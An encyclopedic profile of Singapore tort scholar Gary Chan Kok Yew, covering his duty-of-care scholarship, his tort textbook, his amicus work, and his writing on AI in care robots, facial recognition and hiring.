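# Gary Chan Kok Yew, tort law scholar at Singapore Management University: career, main works and writing on artificial intelligence

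## Education, legal practice and early tort scholarship, 1993–2010

Gary Chan Kok Yew is Professor of Law at the Yong Pung How School of Law at Singapore Management University (SMU). His main field is tort law, which lets people sue, usually for money, over civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. He also writes on health law, ethics and the Singapore legal system, and in recent years on artificial intelligence (AI) in hospitals and workplaces. Tort law matters to AI because people harmed by a system often have no contract with those who built it. If a diagnostic program misses a patient's tumour, for example, she has probably never dealt with the programmers. Unless a statute covers her case, a court has to decide who owed her care, and how much, using rules that judges developed in cases about things like contaminated ginger beer and cracked foundations.

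### Tort law in outline

If a school caretaker mops a corridor without putting out a warning sign, and a pupil slips and breaks her wrist, she would sue in negligence, the tort of causing damage by breaching a legal duty to take reasonable care. She must first establish that the caretaker owed this duty of care to her or to people in her position. Nobody would dispute that school staff owe it to pupils. She must then prove breach, which means that the caretaker fell below the standard of care expected of a reasonable caretaker. The breach must also have caused the injury, so her claim would fail if she had tripped over her own shoelace. Her loss must not be too remote. A broken wrist is an ordinary result of a fall, but the school would hardly have to pay for a bicycle stolen while she was in the emergency department. She must also prove her losses and put a figure on them. The school may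 still have a defence. If she was sprinting, a judge could reduce her damages for her share of the blame.

The caretaker may have no money, so it matters who else has to pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The school is normally not vicariously liable if it hired an outside cleaning company, because the company is an independent contractor. The pupil might then argue that the school owed her a non-delegable duty, which means it must ensure the task is done with care even when it hires someone else to do it. Courts recognise such duties only in special relationships, which can include the one between school and pupil. Strict liability goes further because it requires no proof of fault, so the school would have to pay for every slip on its floors, whether or not there was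 a warning sign.

### From the courts to a business school

Chan took his first law degree at the National University of Singapore in 1993 and a master's in law at SOAS, University of London, in 1996. Most of his later study was outside law. His Singapore Management University faculty profile, *Gary CHAN Kok Yew*, lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy from London (2000), a master's in Southeast Asian studies from the National University of Singapore (2001) and a master's in the philosophy of religion and ethics from Birmingham (2016). His curriculum vitae, *Gary Chan Kok Yew* (2026), also lists, without dates, a bachelor's degree in politics and international relations from London, a master's in the psychology and neuroscience of mental health from King's College London and a graduate diploma in psychology from Exeter. He joined the Singapore bar in 1994 and the New York bar in 2006.

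He began his career in 1993 as an Assistant Registrar of the Supreme Court, a junior judicial officer who deals largely with applications before trial. He held that post until 1996 and was also a Magistrate in the Subordinate Courts in 1995 and 1996. He then worked as a corporate lawyer at Wong Partnership (1997–1998), legal manager at Singapore Telecommunications (1998–2000), and regional counsel for Equant, a provider of data networks to multinational companies (2000–2002). In 2002 he joined SMU as an assistant professor.

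SMU had no law school at the time. Its lawyers worked in a Law Department inside the Lee Kong Chian School of Business, and the department became a law school only in 2007, according to LitigationEdge's *Singapore Management University Appoints New Dean of Yong Pung How School of Law* (2022). Chan therefore spent his first five years as an academic in a business school. Andrew Phang, a contract and tort scholar, chaired the department when Chan arrived. Phang held the post from 2001 to 2004, according to his SMU CV, and later became a judge of Singapore's highest court.

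When the law school opened in 2007, Chan became its associate dean for teaching and curriculum, and he held the post until April 2009. He became an associate professor in 2008 and took charge of continuing legal education in May 2010. His CV does not give the date of his promotion to full professor, but his faculty profile lists it as 2017. That is consistent with Singapore Management University's *SOL Faculty Announcement*, in which the dean called him an associate professor when announcing his appointment to run the Juris Doctor programme from August 2016.

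His early publications on tort cover psychiatric illness from stress at work, the defamation of groups, conspiracy, the duties of banks that receive freezing orders, and, in 2003, defamation on the internet. Of this early work, the Court of Appeal cited a set of articles on duty of care that he wrote with Phang and another SMU colleague, Saw Cheng Lim.

### The case for a return to Anns

Chan, Phang and Saw began with a short note on Australian law, *A Retreat from Bryan v Maloney in Australia?* (Saw, Chan and Phang, 2004), and then wrote a longer piece, *Anns and Junior Books Again?* (Phang, Chan and Saw, 2005). *Of Precedent, Theory and Practice* (Phang, Saw and Chan, 2006) sets out the full argument in 59 pages.

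Their subject was pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If the pupil with the broken wrist gives up piano lessons for a term, her teacher's lost fees are a purely economic loss. One careless act can cause such losses to many people, with no obvious limit. Judges have therefore wanted to restrict who can sue, and have done so mainly through the duty of care.

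*Anns v Merton London Borough Council* (1978) concerned flats with inadequate foundations and the council responsible for inspecting them. In the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, Lord Wilberforce proposed a two-stage test for a duty of care. A judge should first ask whether the parties had a relationship of sufficient "proximity or neighbourhood" that the defendant could reasonably contemplate that carelessness might harm the claimant. If so, a duty arose provisionally, and the judge should then ask whether any other consideration ought to cancel or limit it. He added that the facts need not match those of an earlier case.

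English judges soon became more cautious. In an Australian case of 1985, Justice Brennan had warned of a "massive extension" of provisional duties, limited only by indefinable considerations, and had urged courts to proceed by small steps from established categories. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a case on the liability of a company's auditors, the House of Lords endorsed that caution and stated three requirements for a duty: foreseeable damage, proximity, and a situation in which it is "fair, just and reasonable" to impose one. It overruled *Anns* in *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1991), holding that a council owed no duty to a later owner of a house for purely financial loss. Lord Keith said that *Anns* was not based on any principle and amounted to judicial legislation.

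Much of the reply by Phang and colleagues concerns the meaning of the first stage of *Anns*. Some critics took it to require only that harm was foreseeable as a matter of fact. On that reading, the three argued, the stage would exclude almost no claims, because a court will nearly always find that some harm was foreseeable. It would also leave a judge trying to derive an "ought" from an "is", which the philosopher David Hume had shown to be illegitimate. They instead read proximity as a legal requirement about the closeness of the relationship between the parties.

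Several English judges had called proximity little more than a label. The three found this puzzling, because courts should stop using the word if it has no content. To give it content, they turned to another Australian judge, Justice Deane, who had distinguished physical closeness in space and time, circumstantial closeness (such as that of a professional and a client) and causal closeness between the conduct and the loss. They thought that none of these settled what counts as close, and that the causal kind arguably belonged to a different element of negligence. They found the most practical guide in two further ideas that Deane had mentioned, the defendant's assumption of responsibility for taking care and the claimant's reasonable reliance on it. They treated these as two aspects of the same idea.

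They wanted courts, as far as possible, to consider policy, meaning the interests of the wider community, only at the second stage. They mainly criticised the Supreme Court of Canada, which had let public considerations into both stages in *Cooper v Hobart* (2001), where an investor sued the regulator of a mortgage broker. They thought a court should first consider the two parties before it, and feared that if a judge began with policy, it would influence the rest of the analysis. They conceded that the stages would overlap in practice.

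Last, they compared *Anns* with *Caparo*. They took factual foreseeability for granted, equated proximity with the first stage of *Anns*, and equated "fair, just and reasonable" with the second. They concluded that the tests were the same in substance and that *Anns* was preferable because it was simpler. This is a modest conclusion for so long an article, and Lord Hoffmann had already given a reason to doubt it. He said that a court applying *Anns* presumes a duty and looks for reasons against it, while a court applying *Caparo* starts from decided cases and looks for reasons to go further. The three replied that a court using *Anns* properly would also insist on legal proximity and consult the earlier cases, but this reply works only if one already accepts their reading of the first stage.

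Their argument from precedent is weaker than their argument from clarity. They surveyed six jurisdictions and claimed general support for *Anns* across the Commonwealth, yet by their own account England and Malaysia were exceptions, and Australia was moving away from it. Of the remaining three, Canada applied the test in a form they disliked. Singapore's Court of Appeal had disowned *Anns* in 1999, though they argued with some force that it had still applied the test in substance.

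### Spandeck and after

The Singapore Court of Appeal took up the question a year later in *Spandeck Engineering (S) Pte Ltd v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007). A building contractor had agreed to redevelop a medical facility at an army camp for S$31.78 million, and the defendant agency certified how much the contractor should be paid as work went on. The contractor said the agency had carelessly certified too little. It had lost its right to take the dispute to arbitration by transferring the contract to another company about halfway through the work, so it sued the agency in negligence for losses of about S$3.8 million.

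Singapore judges were then using a two-stage process for pure economic loss and the *Caparo* test for physical damage. The court replaced both with a single test for every kind of damage. The harm must first have been factually foreseeable. If it was, the judge asks whether there was legal proximity, and then whether policy considerations weigh against a duty, comparing decided cases at each stage. A novel situation does not bar a claim. Chief Justice Chan Sek Keong, who wrote for the court, admitted that this was "basically a restatement of the two-stage test in *Anns*" with foreseeability added as a threshold.

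The contractor still lost. The agency could foresee that low certificates would leave the contractor short of money, but there was no proximity between them, because the contract allowed the contractor to take its employer, the government, to arbitration. The judges added that even if there had been proximity, policy would have ruled out a duty that interfered with the contractual arrangements.

The judgment cites the 2006 article at five points. The first only notes that the contractor's lawyers had relied on it, and two more refer readers to its discussion of the first stage and its survey of Commonwealth law. In the other two, which matter more, the court agreed with the article's three authors that it was "puzzling, to say the least" for judges to dismiss proximity as a label, and quoted their view that reliance and assumption of responsibility belong together. The court also went further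 than they had. Its test covers physical injury as well, whereas they had argued mainly about pure economic loss, and it was more willing to treat Deane's three kinds of closeness as giving proximity its substance.

It is hard to say how much of this is Chan's influence. He wrote the article with two others, one of whom, Phang, had since become a judge and was one of the three who heard the appeal. Phang had also set out similar views in an earlier judgment, *Sunny Metal*, and the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted his remark there that factual foreseeability will almost always be satisfied. The article plainly helped to shape the reasoning in *Spandeck*, but its ideas could also reach the court directly through Phang.

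Courts soon applied the test to other kinds of harm. In *Ngiam Kong Seng v Lim Chiew Hock*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2008) applied it to psychiatric injury after a road accident, using three factors from an English case to assess proximity. Chan published a four-page note the same year, *Three Proximities, Public Policy and the Discarded Page: The Singapore Approach* (Chan, 2008). The title looks like a pun on *Page v Smith*, a House of Lords decision on psychiatric harm, so the note is probably about *Ngiam*. He was already writing about the Singapore test three years before the first edition of his textbook on the country's tort law.

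## The Singapore tort textbook and work for the courts, 2010–2026

Singapore had its own test for a duty of care from 2007, set out in *Spandeck*, but no textbook on its tort law. Lawyers and students relied on English books, which mentioned *Spandeck* in a footnote at most. Chan wrote the first such textbook, *The Law of Torts in Singapore* (Chan and Lee, 2011), with contributions from his SMU colleague Lee Pey Woan. Academy Publishing, the imprint of the Singapore Academy of Law, published the 783-page book in August 2011 in a series for legal practitioners.

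### Why Singapore needed its own book

Goh Yihan, then an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore, reviewed *The Law of Torts in Singapore* for the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies* (Goh, 2011). He cited figures from his earlier study with Paul Tan: Singapore courts referred to fewer than 20 local cases a year in their tort decisions before 1991, and to more than 90 in 2007. The courts had also begun to require lawyers to cite local decisions ahead of foreign ones. Until the book came out, lawyers had to piece together an account of the local decisions from case notes.

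The duty of care was Goh's main example. English lawyers usually explain it through three cases, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), *Anns* and *Caparo*. Goh thought Singapore had two trilogies of its own, one from before *Spandeck* and one that began with it. A student using an English book would learn the three requirements in *Caparo* and then have to work out how much of that the Singapore Court of Appeal had replaced.

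In the preface, Chan described the book's aim as a synthesis of Singapore decisions, statutes and commentary that also drew on "the deep reservoir of English and Commonwealth precedents". The chapter on duty of care therefore sets *Spandeck* against the history of negligence in England. The book also shows where a local statute alters the result. A defendant sued for false imprisonment may argue that the arrest was lawful, which in Singapore depends on the Criminal Procedure Code. In a claim for battery, meaning unlawful physical contact, the Mental Capacity Act may protect a defendant who was caring for someone unable to make decisions.

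### Chapters, authors and readers

The book has twenty chapters. The first explains theories of what tort law is for and relates the law's development to the character of Singapore society, which Goh had not seen in any other book. Negligence takes up the largest share. Other chapters cover deliberate harm to the person, breach of statutory duty, interference with land and goods, defamation, false statements, the economic torts (such as conspiracy), privacy, and the abuse of legal process or public office. General chapters cover who can sue and be sued, vicarious liability and remedies.

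In the first edition of Chan and Lee's *The Law of Torts in Singapore*, Chan wrote seventeen chapters, Lee wrote two, and they shared one. In the second edition, for which the publisher lists an author for every chapter, Chan wrote sixteen alone, including all six on negligence and both on defamation. Lee again wrote two, on interference with goods and on the economic torts, and they shared the chapters on false representations and on parties. Goh called Chan the book's "stated author", and the publisher's catalogue, *SAL AP e-Catalogue 2021* (Singapore Academy of Law, 2021), credits Lee with "chapter contributions". But library records and judges cite the two as joint authors.

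Goh's verdict was very favourable. He had the impression that Chan and Lee "have read almost every single torts case" in the official law reports. He expected first-year students to be the most grateful readers, because the style was accessible and a chart at the end of a topic set out the issues and possible answers. He also liked that they kept long statements of their own opinions in separate sections, so that readers could tell what the courts had decided from what Chan or Lee thought they should have decided.

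Goh's criticisms were small. The footnotes cite a great deal of academic writing, but the book has no bibliography. It also stops at 31 December 2010, so it just missed *Animal Concerns Research & Education Society v Tan Boon Kwee*, which further applied the *Spandeck* test, and *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, an important UK Supreme Court decision on hard questions of causation. Both decisions were important, but Goh conceded that this second complaint was perhaps unfair, given how publishing works. He taught at the other main law school at the time, though he and Chan later published a case note together.

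Chan has also made games for the students who use the book. He, Tan Swee Liang and other colleagues designed a digital roll-and-move board game for the torts course and published a paper about its design in 2017. A virtual reality game for the same course, *Mind the Drone*, followed. SMU named him its most innovative teacher for 2013–2014.

### The later editions

The second edition is more than a hundred pages longer than the first. Its publication date differs between records. The publisher's web page gives December 2015, while the publisher's catalogue and Chan's CV give 2016. SMU's repository gives January 2015 under *The Law of Torts in Singapore* (Chan and Lee, 2015), but that seems too early, since the book discusses the Community Disputes Resolution Act 2015. The book most likely came out at the end of 2015.

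That act lets people sue neighbours who unreasonably disturb them at home. The new edition covers it and the Protection from Harassment Act, which also created a new claim. It discusses several major judgments from the previous five years, including two on the duties of solicitors. Another, *Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken v Asia Pacific Breweries*, is about vicarious liability. A finance manager at a brewery had fraudulently borrowed from banks in the company's name, and the banks wanted the company to pay. The edition also adds new decisions on conspiracy and on the liability of people who occupy land, and draws comparisons with other Commonwealth countries where they help.

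A third edition had not appeared by September 2026, when Chan's Singapore Management University CV listed it as forthcoming that year, with Aaron Yoong as a third author. It is unclear whether the new edition will deal with AI. None of the chapter titles in the second edition mentions technology, and Chan has so far written about tort and technology in other books.

### Yearly reviews and a study of defamation

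Chan and Kumaralingam Amirthalingam, a professor at the National University of Singapore, have written the chapter on tort decisions in the Singapore Academy of Law's *Annual Review of Singapore Cases* for every year from 2010 to 2025. Lawyers can use it to follow new decisions between editions of the textbook. For 2020, in *Tort Law* (Amirthalingam and Chan, 2020), they picked the ten decisions they considered most significant, on subjects that included medical negligence, time limits for suing and breach of confidence. They did the same for 2021 in *Tort Law* (Amirthalingam and Chan, 2021), calling the year "relatively calm" apart from a noticeable rise in claims for conspiracy and fraud. Hannah Lim Yee-Fen joined them for the latest review, *Tort Law* (Amirthalingam, Chan and Lim, 2026).

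Two specialists select the ten cases each year, so the reviews are a better guide to changes in legal doctrine than to what most claimants sue over. Chan also presented his selection directly to judges, giving the year-in-review lecture on tort at the Singapore Judicial College, which trains the country's judges, each year from 2020 to 2023. He has sat on the selection panel for the *Singapore Law Reports* since July 2022.

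The Judicial College had earlier funded his main piece of empirical research, the 216-page *Tort Of Defamation Before The Singapore Courts 1965–2015* (Chan, 2016), with a grant in 2015. Defamation is the tort of harming someone's reputation by a statement to others. Chan collected data on the defamation cases that Singapore courts had decided in the fifty years since independence, and examined which countries' decisions the judges had used, what kinds of source these were, and how the pattern had changed over time. According to the Singapore Academy of Law, he also compared the defamation law of England, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Separate chapters cover what a claimant must prove, the defences, the remedies, and cross-border disputes.

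The question matters because Singapore inherited English law and then set out to build its own. If judges cite English cases out of habit, those citations should become less common as local cases accumulate, but judges who find foreign reasoning useful may keep citing it and draw on more places. A count of citations alone cannot settle this, since a judge may cite a case only to reject it, so Chan had reason to compare the law itself as well. The Singapore Court of Appeal made a similar point two years later, in a case on which it had asked for his advice. The judges wrote that the number of cases going one way is "at best a quantitative measure" and that it matters more whether their reasoning is sound.

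### Adviser to the court in Lee Tat

That case was *Lee Tat Development Pte Ltd v Management Corporation Strata Title Plan* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2018). Chan took part as amicus curiae, an independent lawyer or scholar whom a court asks for an opinion on a point of law. The parties had been in court since the 1970s over a narrow strip of land that residents of the Grange Heights condominium used to reach the main road. The Court of Appeal held in 2005 that the residents had a right of way over the strip, but in 2008 it held that they did not. Lee Tat, the company that owned the strip, then sued the condominium's management corporation for fighting the earlier cases.

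Two of Lee Tat's four claims raised a question no Singapore court had settled. A person can sue for malicious prosecution if someone had them prosecuted for a crime maliciously and without reasonable cause. Lee Tat wanted the court to extend this tort to ordinary civil lawsuits. It also asked the court to recognise a tort of abuse of process, which means using a lawsuit for a purpose unconnected with what it could properly achieve.

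British judges had recently accepted the first of these ideas, though narrowly. In *Crawford Adjusters v Sagicor*, an executive at an insurance company had vowed to destroy a loss adjuster professionally. The company sued the adjuster for fraud, and the executive made sure the press knew. The company dropped the case shortly before trial, after invoices turned up that undermined its claim. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, allowed the adjuster's own claim by three votes to two. The UK Supreme Court accepted the same idea in *Willers v Joyce*, by five to four.

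The five Singapore judges unanimously refused to do the same. They thought the principle that every wrong deserves a remedy did not settle the dispute, which was about whether the law should treat this conduct as a wrong. In their view, malicious prosecution exists mainly to control the abuse of state power. They kept a few established exceptions in civil law, such as malicious petitions to wind up a company, where the damage can occur before the victim can respond.

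The judges cited Chan's advice by name when they compared criminal and civil cases. They said a criminal charge carries a stigma that a lawsuit generally does not. They accepted that a lawsuit can sometimes seriously harm a reputation, but agreed with Chan that this usually happens when the allegation resembles a crime, such as fraud. This point could have helped either side. It explains why most defendants in civil cases need no such protection, but it also fits the loss adjuster's case. It could be used to argue for a narrower tort, limited to baseless allegations of fraud. The judges quoted with approval Lord Sumption, a British judge who had considered that limit and found no logical basis for it.

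Most of their other reasons concerned the new tort's effects on other law and on the courts. Tort law generally ignores motive, so spite does not make a lawful act wrongful. Parties can speak in court without fear of a defamation claim, and the new tort would have let opponents get around that protection. The judges feared that bitter litigants would sue over old lawsuits and that honest ones would be afraid to sue at all. Courts could already strike out abusive claims early and order the losing side to pay costs.

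The fear of a flood of lawsuits is the weakest part of the judges' reasoning. They cited a study of Ontario, which had widened the tort without one, but said that Ontario was one province and Singapore might differ. They relied instead on their own experience of how people behave in litigation. The argument about free speech in court does not depend on such predictions and is harder to answer. Lee Tat lost on all four claims. The judges remarked that if they had recognised the new torts, the management corporation could have used them to sue Lee Tat.

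The judges thanked Chan for a "masterly survey" of the law across the common law world, and added that they had not agreed with all his submissions. They did not say which ones they rejected. They turned down both torts, so he may have favoured some form of at least one, but that is a guess. The thanks came from people who knew him. Andrew Phang, who wrote the judgment, was his co-author on *Anns*, and the year before, Chan had published a tribute to the tort work of another of the judges, Chao Hick Tin.

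The judgment also cites the textbook as authority for the immunity that protects what people say in court. The passage comes from one of the defamation chapters that Chan wrote alone, and the Court of Appeal had already cited it in *Goh Lay Khim v Isabel Redrup Agency* (2017). In both cases the judges cited it for a settled rule, as courts normally do with textbooks, which shows trust in Chan's account of the law more than influence over its direction. His part in the articles behind *Spandeck* is better evidence of influence. According to his CV, Malaysia's highest court, the Federal Court, has also cited his work.

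Chan served as amicus curiae again in 2019, also on tort law, though his CV does not name the case. In the same year, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2019) rejected another claim for abuse of process, in a dispute about a defamation suit, because it had ruled out such claims in *Lee Tat*. Chan's survey for the *Journal of the Malaysian Judiciary*, *Recent judicial developments in Singapore tort law* (Chan, 2020), covers both torts that the court had refused to accept, along with punitive damages and the personal liability of company directors.

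## How his research turned to artificial intelligence, 2015–2025

Chan's first publication on technology was a 2003 note on *Dow Jones v Gutnick*, a defamation case decided by Australia's highest court. He later told Rebecca Tan of SMU's research office that the case had drawn him to the subject. Joseph Gutnick, a mining businessman who lived in the Australian state of Victoria, had sued there over an article in the American business magazine *Barron's* about his dealings. The magazine's owner, Dow Jones, wanted the trial held in the United States, where it kept its servers and where defamation claims are much harder to win. The judges allowed the Australian claim because Gutnick was suing only over his reputation in Victoria, where people had downloaded the article.

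A person who sues for defamation must prove that the words were defamatory, that they referred to the claimant, and that the defendant published them, meaning communicated them to at least one other person. These requirements can be harder to apply online. In 2015 Chan wrote about a Singapore case in which the judge had to decide whether the comments under a Facebook post formed a single publication. A comment like "just like last time" is harmless alone, but it could damage a restaurant owner's reputation if the comments above it are about food poisoning.

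### Does a search engine publish its results?

In *Search engines and internet defamation*, Chan (2019) asked whether a search engine company publishes the search suggestions, snippets, images and links it displays. For example, when a patient types in a dentist's name, the search bar might suggest adding the word "fraud". An algorithm produces that suggestion, largely from what other people have searched for, and probably nobody at the company has seen it. Whether the company has published it matters because defamation is a tort of strict liability. If the company is a publisher, the dentist need not prove that anyone meant to harm her, though the company may still have a defence.

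Chan had hinted at his view in the interview with Tan, from about 2016. An English court had held that search engines were not liable, because they did not control what their web crawlers found. Chan saw "a slight shift" in Australia and New Zealand towards the view that search engine companies do have some control, because they program the algorithms. He added that they arguably also profit from how they program them. He was describing judges' decisions, but the reasons he picked out favour holding the companies responsible.

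These reasons, however, apply to everything a search engine shows. A company controls and profits from its algorithm as a whole, so it would become the publisher of every result, including those it could not have known about. Ashby (2025), in *Can a Search Engine … [Be Held Liable for Defamation]?*, argued for a narrower rule, that a search engine is liable only if it knows of the defamatory words and fails to remove them within a reasonable time. Australian law has also moved away from the trend that Chan noticed. Ashby records that its High Court held in 2022 that Google was not a publisher in a case about its search results. The argument from control still seems stronger for Autocomplete, where the software puts the phrase together, than for a link to a page that somebody else wrote. The makers of most AI systems are in a similar position, since they design and profit from the system but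 do not choose each output.

### Ethics and the research programme

Chan also came to AI through ethics. He had co-edited a textbook on ethics and social responsibility since 2009, and its 2016 edition has a chapter on technology that he wrote with David Smith. In October 2017 he moderated a conference panel on liability for "artificial artefacts", from Siri to self-driving cars.

The next year, Singapore's National Research Foundation, a government body, began funding a programme at SMU's law school on the governance of AI and data use. His SMU CV lists the programme among his grants, from 2018 to the present. That November he presented a paper in Jerusalem on care robots, and in 2019 he gave two talks on AI in hiring and one on AI in medical services. The timing suggests that the programme drew him further into the field. In the published version of the care robots paper, he thanked the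 foundation for its support. SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance publicised the paper in *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots* (2020) and described him as a professor from the centre.

### Care robots

Care robots lift patients, remind them to take medicine and keep them company. PARO, a robotic seal developed in Japan to comfort people with dementia, makes high-pitched sounds and moves its head and tail when someone touches it. In *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots*, Chan (2020) accepted that such machines are useful but warned that a confused patient may take one for a living companion, because designers can make robots seem caring even though they have no feelings. He also warned that patients may become too attached to a robot, while relatives and nurses leave too much of the work to it. The robots also collect intimate data, which their manufacturers can access.

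Chan thought the existing guidelines on robots were too general to help a designer much, so he looked for a more useful ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges an act by the total happiness it produces, would require a robot to predict far more than it can. Immanuel Kant's ethics would require it to understand what it means to treat a person as an end and never merely as a means. Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, gives few definite instructions. Chan preferred the ethics of care, which began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan in the 1980s. Unlike most other theories, which start from universal rules, it starts from relationships and the needs of particular people.

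Chan relied mainly on Joan Tronto's version of care ethics. She held that good care has four elements: attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence, and responsiveness to how the person reacts. For a robot that helps an old man wash, attentiveness might mean announcing itself before it enters the bathroom and turning off its video camera. Competence would mean moving him safely. Chan combined these elements with established principles of medical ethics, such as respect for a patient's own decisions. If the man refuses his pills, the robot has to weigh that refusal against the harm of missing a dose. Chan's example was a robot called Nao, which a doctor can instruct on how much harm a missed dose would do and how soon.

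His rule on deception is the most specific part of the article. He discussed a device called Simulated Presence, which plays a recording of a relative's side of a telephone conversation to someone with Alzheimer's disease. The patient may take it for a new call every time. Chan would allow deception of vulnerable people only under four conditions:

- the developer's intentions towards the patient are ethical;
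- the patient really does benefit;
- no workable alternative exists;
- the deception interferes with the patient's autonomy no more than other means would.

He took the first two from earlier work by Frances Grodzinsky and colleagues and added the others as extra protection. For the recording, the hardest requirement to meet is probably that there be no alternative, because the relative could often telephone instead. Above all, he recommended that robots assist human carers and never replace them, with a nurse supervising any task a robot takes on.

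However, Chan held the theories to different standards. He objected to Kant's ethics partly because a robot could not understand it, but he accepted outwardly caring behaviour as enough for a robot to satisfy the ethics of care. If outward behaviour is enough, designers could also build a robot that follows Kantian rules without understanding them. His argument that the ethics of care gives more concrete guidance in this setting is stronger, because it does not depend on what a robot can understand.

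Tamir (2025) made a broader objection in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*. Tamir argued that the ethics of care is about relationships between people, who remember being cared for and can respond to one another, whereas a robot has no motive to care and cannot really reciprocate. Tamir added that the theory predates these machines, so it offers little help with technical questions such as how a system's workings should be explained. Tamir proposed a separate "ethics of techno-care" that would borrow from the ethics of care, medical ethics and the ethics of AI and robots. (The paper cites Chan as "Yew", mistaking part of his given name for his surname.)

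Chan had already answered much of Tamir's objection in his article. He conceded that robots cannot feel care, and he was writing for the people who design and supervise them. Tamir was mainly concerned with robots replacing human carers, which Chan opposed. Their views on deception are also close, since Tamir would permit only as much as the patient's well-being requires. Tamir's objection is stronger on responsibility. Chan held that the nurse, the designer and even the patient all remain morally responsible, but he did not explain how they should share that responsibility. A judge deciding who pays for an injury would need a more definite answer.

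### Facial recognition and mental health apps

Chan used the concept of trust again in a 2021 article on facial recognition. Several American states had restricted the technology, and the European Commission had considered a five-year ban. Chan argued that blanket bans go too far because they also rule out good uses, such as finding a missing child or helping a blind person get around. The podcast Research Pod devoted an episode to the article.

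He took the risks seriously, though. The software can identify people without their consent, and people whose facial data leaks cannot change their faces as they would a password. American officials had found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces. Chan therefore wanted "calibrated" trust, based on the people and organisations involved, legal and ethical standards, and how organisations use the technology. He thought organisations should tell people when they use the software, obtain their consent, and use the data only for the agreed purpose. Regulators could set a minimum level of accuracy, and a person could check each match or look for other evidence.

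Chan thought the decision to use the software at all should depend on its benefits and risks in each setting. He would allow a use with high benefits and low risks, but saw no justification for one with high risks and little benefit. If both were high, the user would have to consider whether safeguards could reduce the risks, or whether the purpose was important enough to accept them.

Police work is a typical case in which both are high, and trust is a poor guide there. According to Research Pod, Americans are more willing to accept facial recognition for law enforcement than for commerce, yet a false match could put an innocent person in a cell, while one in a shop may only embarrass a customer. Suspects are unlikely to consent, so the main protections are accuracy and human checks. But Chan had warned in the care robots article that people tend to underestimate how often machines make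 mistakes, so an officer who checks a match may simply accept it.

In 2022 he published *Mind the Gaps*, an article on mental health apps. People can download these apps without seeing a doctor, so there may be no professional to notice bad advice. His Singapore Management University CV lists two talks on the subject in late 2021, one on regulating the apps and the other on whether Singapore's approach makes them trustworthy. The article's subtitle refers to both "assessing" and "enhancing" their trustworthiness, so he presumably thought the existing safeguards fell short.

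### Hiring by algorithm

Chan (2024) pointed out in *AI employment decision-making* that employers use AI to advertise jobs, shortlist applicants, interview them and make the final choice, and that it can introduce bias at every stage. This bias may be hard to detect because many of these systems are opaque. He had presented this work at SMU and in Seoul in 2019.

He proposed what he called the equal opportunity merit principle. Broadly, everyone should have a fair chance to compete, and employers should choose on qualities that matter for the job. He combined it with explainable AI, meaning methods that give reasons for a system's output in a form its audience can follow. Here the audiences were the employers who use the system and the applicants it affects. He wanted both the principle and the explanations built into the design and use of hiring systems, so that the process would be as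 fair as possible.

Suppose a logistics company in Singapore wants to hire a warehouse manager. Its advertising software shows the vacancy mostly to men, because men clicked on earlier advertisements. A well-qualified woman who never sees it has no chance to be considered on her merits, so the company should change how it advertises. Its shortlisting software, trained on previous hires who were nearly all men, gives extra points to former army sergeants. This strongly favours men, who have to do national service in Singapore. The company then has to ask what the job needs. Experience of running a team is relevant, but people can also get it outside the army, so the software should give the same credit to someone who ran a hospital kitchen.

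Explanations could help the company find this problem. Some systems, including the one in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management*, show recruiters how much weight the software gives to each attribute. A recruiter might notice the points for army service and question them. If the company told a rejected applicant that she scored badly on leadership, she could point out that the software had missed her years in the kitchen.

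The danger in the example is real. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on its past hiring data, and the tool discriminated against women, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *AI’s hiring practices need a human touch* (2026).

Part of Chan's proposal is close to official policy in Singapore. The manpower minister, Tan See Leng, said that employers must follow the national guidelines on fair and merit-based employment whatever technology they use, as People Matters reported. Tripartite Alliance Limited, which promotes fair employment practices in Singapore, advises employers to explain in simple terms what the AI does and to give applicants someone to contact with questions or appeals. Chan also wanted applicants to understand the system's output as well as its role in the process.

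His principle helps less with disadvantages that arise before someone applies for a job. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which applies the philosopher John Rawls's ideas to AI, includes the example of a recommendation algorithm that influences which skills people develop and which jobs they look for. If such an algorithm has steered women away from logistics for years, a fair shortlist may still contain few women. Chan's aim was a fair hiring process, and one employer can hardly be expected to correct all earlier disadvantages.

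*Rejected by an AI?* found that explanations can make applicants see selection by AI as fairer. That is welcome if the process is fair, but a biased employer could use a reassuring explanation to discourage complaints. The company in the example should therefore also compare how many qualified men and women its software shortlists.

### Returning to private law

By 2021 Chan was also writing about AI in his main field, tort law. That year he and his SMU colleague Man Yip edited *AI, Data and Private Law: Translating Theory into Practice*. Private law covers disputes between people or companies, for example over contracts, torts and property. The editors titled their introduction "The Theory-Practice Interface", and their theme was what happens to legal theory when people apply it to AI and data. Chan also contributed a chapter on medical AI and negligence.

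Chan wrote about tort and technology more generally for *Law and Technology in Singapore*, a 756-page introduction for students, lawyers and laypeople. LawNet's *Law and Technology in Singapore* (2021) lists the book's editors, who included Andrew Phang, his co-author on *Anns*, and Goh Yihan, who had reviewed his textbook. Chan wrote the tort chapter with Amirthalingam and Hannah Lim Yee-Fen, and the three revised it for the second edition in 2025.

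They thought that courts could adapt tort law to new technology, but only within limits. One of their examples, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Who's Liable When Machines Make Mistakes?* (2025), was *ACB v Thomson Medical*, in which a fertility clinic used sperm from the wrong donor. The Singapore court refused to award the full cost of raising the child, but it created a new kind of damages for the loss of "genetic affinity". The clinic's mistake was clear, but the loss was hard to describe. With a driverless car, the injury is usually easy to describe, but it may be very hard to show who was careless.

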